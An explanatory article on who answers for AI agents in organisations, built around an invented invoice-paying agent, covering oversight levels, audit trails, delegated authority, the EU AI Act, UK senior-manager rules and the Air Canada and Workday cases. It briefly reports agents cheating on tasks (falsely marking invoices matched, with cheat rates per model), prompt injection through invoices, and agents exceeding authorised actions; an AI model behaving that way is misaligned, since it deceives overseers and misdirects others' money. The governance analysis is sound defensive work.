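# Accountability for AI agents in organisations: responsibility, audit rights, training and the power to pause or contest their work

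## AI agents and what it means to answer for them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal. If someone asks about an unpaid invoice, a chatbot replies with text, but an agent with the right permissions can open the accounting system, find the invoice, compare it with the order and send the money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work, and much of the appeal is that nobody has to approve each step. Accountability for AI agents concerns who answers for what the agents do, to whom, and with what consequences. The subject draws on law, contracts and, to a surprising extent, ordinary staffing.

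There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent, but most current products have a similar structure. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes this structure for companies that deploy agents. A language model plans the work, using written instructions and sometimes a memory of earlier tasks. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, change a file or carry out a transaction. The agent also has controls, such as limits on which systems it can open, and a log that records what it did, when, with which permission and on whose behalf.

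How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its range of actions and its autonomy. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and what those tools allow. An agent that can only read a database poses less risk than one that can write to it, as does an agent confined to a test environment compared with one that can reach outside services. Some agents operate a whole computer and browser, so they can do nearly anything a person at that computer could do. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself. An agent instructed to use its own judgement has many more decisions to make than one that follows a detailed procedure.

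An agent's autonomy and its access to systems can vary independently. An agent that chooses its own steps but has read-only access may produce a bad report, and someone may act on it, but the agent itself can't move money. A tightly scripted agent with access to the bank can repeat one faulty step all day. IMDA also counts reversibility among the risk factors, which matters a good deal for payments because a company can correct a wrong entry in its own ledger in a minute but may be unable to recover money sent to a stranger's account.

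### The parties around one agent

In an invented example, a company's agent pays 2,000 supplier invoices in an eight-hour day. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and a delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details and releases the payment.

The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. It bought the agent from a vendor, the company that builds or sells the product. The vendor built the product on an AI model trained by another company, the model developer. One firm can fill more than one of these roles. The user is the employee in accounts who starts the agent each morning and reads its summary in the evening. The suppliers are the people affected. They did not choose to deal with an agent and may not know that one exists.

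This arrangement can fail in several ways. The model can misread an invoice or invent a match. The outsider who wrote the invoice can hide instructions in it that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent can also cheat, for example by marking an invoice as matched when it never found a delivery record. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, the share of test runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figures depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78% on another test, CheatBench. None of these rates carries over directly to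 invoices, but even a rare fault will occur regularly if an agent repeats a task 2,000 times a day.

When a payment goes wrong, each party can blame another. The user followed the vendor's manual, the vendor blames the permissions the company set, and the model developer didn't know about the supplier. IMDA warns that having many parties involved diffuses accountability, and recommends that organisations clearly define each party's responsibilities.

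### Two thousand payments a day

Suppose the company decides that a person should check every payment before it leaves. At two minutes each, 2,000 payments a day would take about 67 hours to check. Eight people working full shifts would still leave a few hours of checking undone, and employing them would use up much of the saving that the agent was meant to bring. The employee who starts the agent in the morning could not do the checking alone, because a payment goes out roughly every 14 seconds.

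The alternative is to check fewer payments, but more thoroughly. The riskiest 5% comes to 100 payments. At ten minutes each, they take about 17 hours, which is work for two people. Ten minutes is long enough to open the purchase order and ring a supplier about a new account number.

But someone must then decide which 5% to review. The obvious rule is to review payments above a certain size, but anyone who learns the threshold can invoice just below it. New suppliers and recently changed bank details are probably better signals, though they may produce 40 cases on one day and 300 on another. The company could also let the agent flag its own doubtful cases, which takes little effort but means the agent selects which of its own work gets reviewed.

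If 20 of the day's payments are wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain one of them on average. A rule that selected half of the errors for review would show reviewers ten, and the other ten would go out. Whoever chose the rule has decided that 1,900 payments a day will go out without human review, and has accepted that some of them will be wrong. That decision affects the company's money and its suppliers' money, and an accounts clerk normally has no authority to make it. Supervising an agent is therefore a matter for the institution, because the clerk can neither check every payment nor decide how many to leave unchecked.

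IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the tightest, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and IMDA gives making a payment as an example. For the invoice agent, either level means at least 2,000 approvals a day. At the third, the agent waits for a person only at critical points or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, a person observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which pushes a busy deployer towards the two looser levels, whether or not anyone planned it.

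Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a reduced-supervision paradox in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on whatever replaces their watching. On their account, someone has to decide before the agent runs what it may do and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep evidence and let people interrupt it. Afterwards, someone has to test the results and repair any damage.

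More approval prompts are a poor answer, because people who click through hundreds of correct proposals tend to stop reading them. This tendency to accept a system's proposals without enough checking is called automation bias. Shi and DiFranzo focus more on where to place checkpoints, the points where an agent must wait for approval before continuing. They would put them before actions that are hard to reverse, at moments of high uncertainty, and wherever an action affects someone other than the person who delegated the task. Payments to suppliers always meet the first and last of these conditions, so checking every payment would bring back the 67 hours. The company still has to choose which payments to check, but it can make sure that approval comes before the money is sent.

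### What accountability requires

Accountability here means the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition comes from public administration and follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which calls the party that owes the explanation the actor and the party that receives it the forum. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. People often use the word more loosely to praise anyone who seems open and conscientious, but the narrower sense is more useful here.

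Under this definition, the actor must have a formal or informal obligation to give an account, so a company that publishes a flattering account of its agents whenever it likes does not meet the definition. The forum must be able to ask questions and reach a judgement, which a general audience usually cannot do. Consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose them every time or even hold the power to do so itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. A consequence can also be mild, or take the form of a power to block or amend the decision.

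Bovens was writing about European institutions, years before anyone deployed a language model, but the definition applies to AI agents with little difficulty. Under it, the actor is a person or an organisation, so an AI agent cannot be the actor. Software can generate a justification on request, sometimes a fluent one, but it cannot pay damages or owe anybody an explanation, so those obligations fall on a person or organisation behind it.

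Finding the person who should answer for a decision is difficult even without AI. Bovens describes a problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum, meaning whoever is owed an account, can respond in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, and avoid searching for individuals. It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. It can hold any one member answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is morally the most adequate approach and takes the most work. The first approach suits an unpaid supplier, which wants its money from the company and has no interest in who configured what. The company's own managers need the last, or at least the second, because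 they have to correct whatever went wrong.

Accountability also involves what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and apply different standards. A finance director may ask whether staff followed the payment rules, a court whether the company met its contract, and an auditor whether the records are complete. One document will rarely satisfy them all.

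Accountability also differs from transparency and control. Transparency supplies a forum with information, but publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Control is wider than accountability and includes ways of directing conduct in advance. A €10,000 cap on each payment is a sensible control, but nobody explains or justifies anything when it takes effect. The power to stop an agent is also a control. Stopping the agent can limit the damage, but the company still owes an explanation of what happened before the stop.

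### Why a log is not enough

Suppose a fraudster sends a forged letter announcing new bank details for a real supplier. The invoice agent updates the supplier's record and pays €9,000 into the fraudster's account. The log is complete. It contains the letter, the change to the record, the transfer, the time of each and the credentials the agent used.

The log covers only part of the first stage in Bovens's definition, in which the actor informs the forum. It does not record why the agent had authority to accept new bank details from a letter or who must explain the payment to the supplier, and it gives the supplier no way to ask. The supplier would not normally see the log, so it would know only that its invoice was overdue.

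Shi and DiFranzo make a similar distinction between a trace, their word for the record of an agent's actions, and evidence for accountability. A trace records an event, while evidence for accountability connects that event to the authority behind it, the policy in force, a responsible actor and a procedure that can change the outcome. They also think that good logs can make matters worse by reassuring an organisation that it has dealt with accountability, while users and outsiders are left to notice and prove errors when it is too late to intervene. Keeping more records does not solve this, and it has its own drawbacks, since detailed logs also capture employees' work and customers' private data.

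They instead propose following a single consequential action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The forged letter shows how the stages connect.

Permission covers who allowed the agent to do what, and until when. The company gave the agent access to supplier records, but that access does not establish which changes it was allowed to make. The action to examine is the one that led to the consequence, which here is arguably the edit to the bank details, since the transfer followed from it. The trace links the edit and the transfer to the letter and to the company's policy. A checkpoint would have made the agent wait before it accepted the new account. Validation is a check based on evidence the agent did not supply, such as a phone call to the number already on file. A second copy of the same model reading the same letter might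 well make the same mistake. Recovery means getting the money back, or paying the supplier again if the bank cannot recover it. Contestation is a challenge to an agent's action by a person it affects, leading to a review that can change the result. To contest the payment, the supplier needs to find out what happened, and needs a payment reference and someone to send the challenge to.

The stages help only if they connect. If the company had a checkpoint for large transfers but none for changes to bank details, it could truthfully tell an auditor that a person approves risky payments and still lose the €9,000.

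### How much of the path is public

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts published since 2020 to see how much of this path an outsider can reconstruct. These were 46 research papers and 17 other items, chiefly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started from known works on tool use, agent security and related subjects, then searched academic databases, official documentation and institutional reports. A document qualified if it described a system that acts beyond a single reply, showed at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, and gave enough detail to assess at least two functions. The selection therefore favours documents that reveal a lot, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that it is not a representative sample.

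For each function, they recorded whether the document showed it clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all. A general promise of a human in the loop counted as a clear checkpoint only if the document also specified when the review happened and which actions it covered. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery.

| Function | Clear, all 63 | Clear, 46 research papers | Clear, 17 other documents | Partial, all 63 |
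|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | 40 | 29 | 11 | 15 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| Checkpoints | 6 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 3 | 1 | 36 |
| Recovery | 2 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| Contestation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 28 |

The drop after the second row is steep, and the last column partly explains it. Most documents mentioned review, validation or rollback, but they tended to leave out when the review takes place, what evidence the checker sees or which effects anyone can undo. Thirty of the 63 documents clearly described effects on third parties, but only one gave a clear case of contestation. It was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, and it described no running agent.

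Research papers may leave out complaints procedures because they have other purposes, such as measuring how well an agent edits code. The 17 other documents are a fairer test and show the same tendency, but the sample is small, and several of them were never meant to describe a product's complaints process either. A single coder also did all of the grading, and the line between "partial" and "unclear" is a matter of judgement. A gap of 40 to 1 would remain even if other coders disagreed about many borderline cases, but the difference between 6 checkpoints and 4 validators might not.

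The larger limit is that the audit measures only what is publicly visible. A vendor may have excellent recovery procedures in an internal manual, and a deployer may run a complaints desk that no technical document mentions. The counts also do not show whether the visible controls work. They are better evidence of what a buyer can learn from reading. A company choosing an invoice agent could expect published material to describe which systems the product can reach and what it records. The company would mostly have to ask the vendor who can halt a payment and what separate evidence anyone uses to check it, and it may have to build its own process for suppliers to seek a remedy.

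## Assigning responsibility inside the organisation

A company that buys an AI agent to process invoices has to decide which of its staff will answer for it, preferably before the agent gets a login. In *AI in financial services* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, collected examples of good and poor practice. It found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who would govern them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps.

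Most of the work of assigning responsibility for an agent resembles what companies already do for employees' accounts. Someone enters the agent in a register, gives it an identity, names an owner, and records whose permissions it uses and what they allow.

### Register, identity and owner

The register is a list of every agent the company runs. Forvis Mazars' *When AI goes rogue* suggests recording each agent's purpose, owner, data access, connected systems, permissions and risk class. It would be sensible to add the vendor and model version, because a change to either can change the agent that the owner agreed to answer for.

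A register of agents soon goes out of date. In their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. Denying access matters more than the comparison, because an agent that somebody set up unofficially cannot reach the payment system until it has an entry, and the company can refuse any entry without an owner. But an employee can bypass this control by giving an agent their own password, because the payment system then identifies only the employee.

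Each agent therefore needs its own identity and keys. If the invoice agent used the clerk's login, the log would show the clerk making 2,000 payments a day. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user.

A separate identity shows which agent acted, but someone still has to find out whether anyone authorised the action. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity.

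IMDA would accept an identity tied to a human user, a department or even a supervising agent. A department is a weak choice because no particular person is responsible, and a supervising agent helps only if the chain eventually reaches a person. It is clearer to name an agent owner who answers for one agent's purpose, permissions and results. For the invoice agent, the obvious candidate is the head of accounts payable, who knows what a correct payment looks like and runs the process around it. An IT manager may understand the software better but could not tell whether the company owes a supplier €4,000. The owner also needs a deputy, so that the register still lists a current employee if the owner leaves.

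### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent can pay a supplier only because someone with authority to pay has delegated some of that authority to it. IMDA recommends that these grants be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable, and that the company record them. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more permission than they have themselves. The six agencies add that agents should not change their own privileges, and should delegate further only with approval, an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

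Suppose a clerk may approve payments up to €1,000 and the head of accounts payable up to €10,000. If the head sets up the agent, it can pay up to €10,000. If the clerk who starts the agent can also give it instructions, the clerk can cause payments up to ten times their own limit. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. The agent's payments should therefore stay within the limits of both the person who instructs it and the person who configured it. Alternatively, the organisation could let the clerk start the agent but not change its instructions.

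Even a well-enforced cap on single payments does not limit the total. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a day of €10,000 each, they come to €20 million, which nobody had in mind when they set the head's limit. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent appears among IMDA's case studies, also caps the total. Before each monthly run, its human resources director issues a credential that sets out which employee records the agent may open, the limits on expenses and a ceiling for the whole bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This is the company's own description of its product, but the idea would suit the invoice agent. Supplier invoices vary more than salaries, though, so a daily ceiling would need more slack and would catch less.

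Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Many companies have one employee change suppliers' bank details and another release payments, so that neither can redirect money alone. If an agent receives both permissions, each from someone entitled to grant it, that separation disappears even though both grants are within the cap. The forged letter succeeded because the same agent accepted the new account and paid into it. Whoever approves access has to review all the agent's permissions, including those granted by other people.

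IMDA acknowledges that current authorisation systems mostly use fixed permissions and assume a single user. They work poorly for agents that act for several people or create other agents. For now, some of these rules will therefore depend on people following a written policy.

### Running, limiting and auditing

The agent owner should not do all the supervising. A head of accounts payable who owns an invoice agent benefits from it because it keeps invoices moving and saves on staff, and on a busy day will be tempted to raise a limit that is holding up payments. So the company separates the people who run the agent from those who set its risk limits and check that the agent stays within them. Internal audit examines the work of both groups and needs to be independent of them.

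Setting limits means deciding what the agent may do alone. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, mostly simple ones like password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. Under the same scoring, the invoice agent might pay a familiar supplier using the bank details on file, but any change to those details would go to a person.

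IMDA's framework divides responsibility for an AI agent among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the route for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams define minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults. The framework offers this division only as an example, and it includes no role for internal audit. It also gives monitoring to the teams that built the agent, who may be slow to conclude that it is working badly.

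PwC Singapore, another of the case studies, has an application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that its purpose is legitimate and remains accountable for responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights. An internal unit called the AI Factory builds and monitors the application and manages model changes so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Internal audit is absent here too. The arrangement seems reasonable for drafts, but it depends heavily on the specialists' final check, which most of the invoice agent's payments don't get.

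In *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), reprinted by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to settle five questions before connecting an agent to real systems or data: who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These questions about people are useful because a vague answer, such as "Finance", is easy to spot.

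For the invoice agent, the company might fill in the roles like this:

| Responsibility | Person | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the use and accept the remaining risk | Finance director | An estimate of how many payments will go wrong, and their value |
| Own the agent | Head of accounts payable | Authority to narrow its work, and a budget for reviewers |
| Approve access | Financial controller, advised by IT security | A list of all its permissions in every system |
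| Set and check limits | Risk manager | Payment data that does not come from the agent |
| Monitor daily work | Payments supervisor and two reviewers | Time to investigate about 100 payments a day |
| Review incidents | Risk manager | The log, and the supplier's version of events |
| Stop the agent | Supervisor on duty, owner or IT security | A working control that needs nobody else's consent |
| Start the agent and report faults | Accounts clerk | A person to report to |
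| Audit the arrangement | Internal audit | Access to the records and people involved |

A smaller company would have to combine some of these jobs, but the person who approves the agent's access should at least not be the one who benefits from its speed.

The finance director's decision is harder than the table suggests, because the six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and releasing money to 2,000 accounts a day is hard to describe as low-risk. The advice is still developing. The NCSC published interim recommendations on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and said that formal guidance would replace them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A company may reasonably judge that its limits and reviewers make the risk acceptable, but somebody senior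 should make that judgement knowingly and sign it.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes part of this arrangement law for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the system's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duty to arrange proper oversight falls on the organisation, which can decide how to organise its own staff and does not have to give each system a single owner.

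The deployer's other duties concern daily operation. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. It must also cooperate with the authorities and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

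Deployers owe several duties to the people affected. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer must tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, if the use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Deployers must also use the provider's information in any data protection assessment the law requires. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, and police need authorisation for certain searches that identify people biometrically from recordings. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

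None of these duties applies yet. Article 26 was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording. The dates in force in December 2026 are:

| High-risk system | Article 26 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

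A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption may be hard to apply to agents, because vendors can replace the underlying model without changing much that the deployer sees. Whether the rules then cover the agent could depend on whether the replacement counts as a significant change in design. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 26.

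The invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 26 anyway. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying a company's suppliers is none of these, though that could change if the company also used the agent to rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The privacy association IAPP recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk. It also observes that teams asked about human oversight tend to produce an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A person's position on a chart is poor evidence that they have the training or authority to oversee the system.

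### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulation puts some of the responsibility on individuals through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named people answer for defined areas of a firm's business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach. A breach in the manager's area does not by itself make the manager liable.

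If the invoice company were a bank, one €9,000 payment to a fraudster might not breach any regulatory rule. But if weak controls over bank details did lead to a breach, the inquiry would examine the responsible senior manager's conduct, including whether they had asked who could change a supplier's account, whether reports of earlier attempts had reached them, and what they did next. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. Because they have always answered for other people's work, the regime is easier to extend to agents than a rule that assumed personal approval.

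The FCA has so far applied the existing regime to AI. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, judged the overall framework sound but expected full autonomy to fit poorly with it. The FCA added no rules in its October publication. It expects senior managers to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, seeking expertise where they need it. Firms should be able to explain who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). On 24 November the regulator repeated that when a firm uses agents, its obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

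It remains unclear how much a manager has to do. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The complaint seems fair for an agent like this one. "Reasonable steps" is a workable standard when managers can compare themselves with established practice, but little exists for a process in which most payments leave without human review. The FCA plans a framework for agentic finance covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Until the framework is in place, a cautious manager will probably keep records of what they asked and decided.

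### Old management or new

How far agents require different management is disputed. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed.

Those who agreed mostly pointed to speed, scale and opacity. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank argued that methods built for work at human pace can't keep track of an agent's changing behaviour, so monitoring has to be automated. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that managers leave many limits unspoken with employees because they rely on their judgement, whereas an agent needs explicit rules about which decisions it may take and when to escalate. An experienced clerk might hesitate over a supplier who changes banks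 twice in a month, but for an agent the company would have to anticipate that case and write a rule for it.

The dissenters thought organisations could adapt existing methods to AI agents. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, noted that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and watching results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai wrote that true governance "starts with a name, not a framework", and regarded calls for new models as a way to avoid naming one accountable human.

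The percentages come from an invited panel, so they show how some informed people were thinking in 2025 but little about managers in general. The wording also makes them harder to interpret, because several dissenters objected to holding software accountable at all, which is different from thinking that current management is enough. Dias is right that delegation is old, but comparing an agent to an employee works less well when the volume of work is high. A clerk who spends two minutes on each invoice handles 240 in a day, and a colleague may notice a bad habit by lunchtime. An agent would have repeated the same mistake far more often by then. The company can keep its existing lines of responsibility, but it needs faster monitoring and more explicit limits on the agent.

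It is hard to establish how many organisations could give Shah a name, because sound survey evidence on the share of agents with a named owner is lacking. A guide from the vendor GLACIS cites a 2024 FCA survey in which 72% of firms reported that executive leadership was accountable for AI uses. That figure does not measure named ownership of agents, since it covers AI in general and "executive leadership" can mean a whole committee. It is also second-hand and comes from one heavily regulated sector.

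### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming a responsible person is that they may serve only to absorb blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

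The accounts clerk is at high risk of being blamed for work they cannot control. The clerk starts the agent and reads the evening summary, so an investigator will find the clerk's name at the start and end of each day's work. If the company lists the clerk as owner, it has a named human but no more control than before. Naming someone more senior does not necessarily help, because a head of accounts payable who needs the finance director's consent to halt payments, or who cannot get the logs from the vendor, is in much the same position.

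Responsibility has to come with matching power, time and information. Article 26 similarly requires authority and support for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The NCSC advises that responsible people be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives are easy to overlook, but if the head's bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly, stopping a suspicious run costs the head money. The UK's reasonable-steps test gives managers some protection because it considers what they could have done, but they must still obtain the time and information themselves.

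A company can check whether an agent's owner has enough power and time to oversee it. It can ask whether the owner could cut the agent's daily volume this afternoon without anyone's approval, whether they have ever refused the agent an extra permission, and how many agents they own. An owner who spends an hour a week on each of 40 agents fills a 40-hour week. If the owner lacks power or time, the company should give them more power or fewer agents, or reduce what the agents may do.

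Some failures will be outside anyone's control, however well responsibility is assigned. For example, a model may misread an invoice in a way no test had revealed. The six agencies warn that when several agents share the approval of a payment, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. People then tend to blame whoever was nearest. The NCSC holds humans accountable for deploying an agent, for the access and safeguards they gave it, and for the consequences of its operation. But a person can decide carefully and still get a bad result, so it seems fairer to judge individuals on their decisions and have the organisation bear the loss.

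In the case of the forged letter, the financial controller would have to explain why one agent could both change bank details and release payments. The head of accounts payable would answer for letting the agent accept a new account on the basis of a letter, if they knew or should have known that it did. The finance director would answer for accepting the risk and for ignoring any warnings. The clerk who pressed start would not be accountable, because they had no way to see the letter. The company would still owe the supplier €9,000.

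## Dividing responsibility between developer, vendor and deployer

The supplier in the forged-letter case can claim its €9,000 from the company. The general law determines what an outsider like the supplier can claim and from whom. Whether the company can recover any of that money from the vendor, or the vendor from the model developer, depends mostly on contracts that outsiders have not signed and usually cannot see. The company still owes the supplier even if the vendor has agreed to cover every loss. Similarly, a company's agreement to bear every loss itself does not stop an injured stranger from suing the vendor.

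### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case on who is responsible to people outside the organisation concerns an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

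In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. People often quote the separate-entity description as the airline's, but it was Rivers's own. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

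The decision has little legal authority. Small-claims tribunals do not bind the courts, and this one decided on written evidence, against an airline that never produced the contract terms it relied on. In an email to other academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the decision low-level and rather superficial in its analysis (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). A better-prepared airline might have proved that its terms excluded liability, or that it had tested the chatbot carefully. Rivers did not explain what careful testing would involve, and had no reason to consider the chatbot's maker, which was not a party. Still, a higher court seems unlikely to accept that a company can leave its customers to seek compensation from a piece of software. The unpaid supplier has an easier case than Moffatt did, because it can collect a debt without proving carelessness.

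### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has put a similar principle into law. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill that created the rule, AB 316, became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

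California's ban on the defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously is largely a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill for senators, found no case in which the defence had worked, and cited Air Canada's attempt to use it. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Lawmakers responded by clarifying that defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that other parties share the fault.

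Defendants can still argue plenty of other points. A vendor could say that the company ignored the manual's advice by letting the agent change bank details. It could also say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That argument is close to the forbidden defence, and courts will have to work out the difference. The statute also gives injured people no new claim, so they must still establish negligence or some other ground for liability.

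### The vendor as an employer's agent

Someone with a claim may want to sue the vendor as well as the deployer, or instead of it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed one way of doing this in hiring cases. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

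Workday replied that it only sells software, whereas the discrimination laws bind employers. But the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for it. Lin reasoned that employers who let Workday's tools reject candidates have delegated a traditional function of an employer. The vendor can then be liable as their agent, whether people or software reject the candidates.

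At the hearing, Lin asked Workday to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers who buy it have no idea. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Without the agency theory, it seemed, nobody would be liable. But if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the theory does not make the spreadsheet's maker the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

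Lin was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminated. Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control, but Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's website on "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

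On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims, as Fellows (2026) reported in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class that could include millions of applicants. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It argues that each customer configures the software differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) puts the certification hearing in March 2027.

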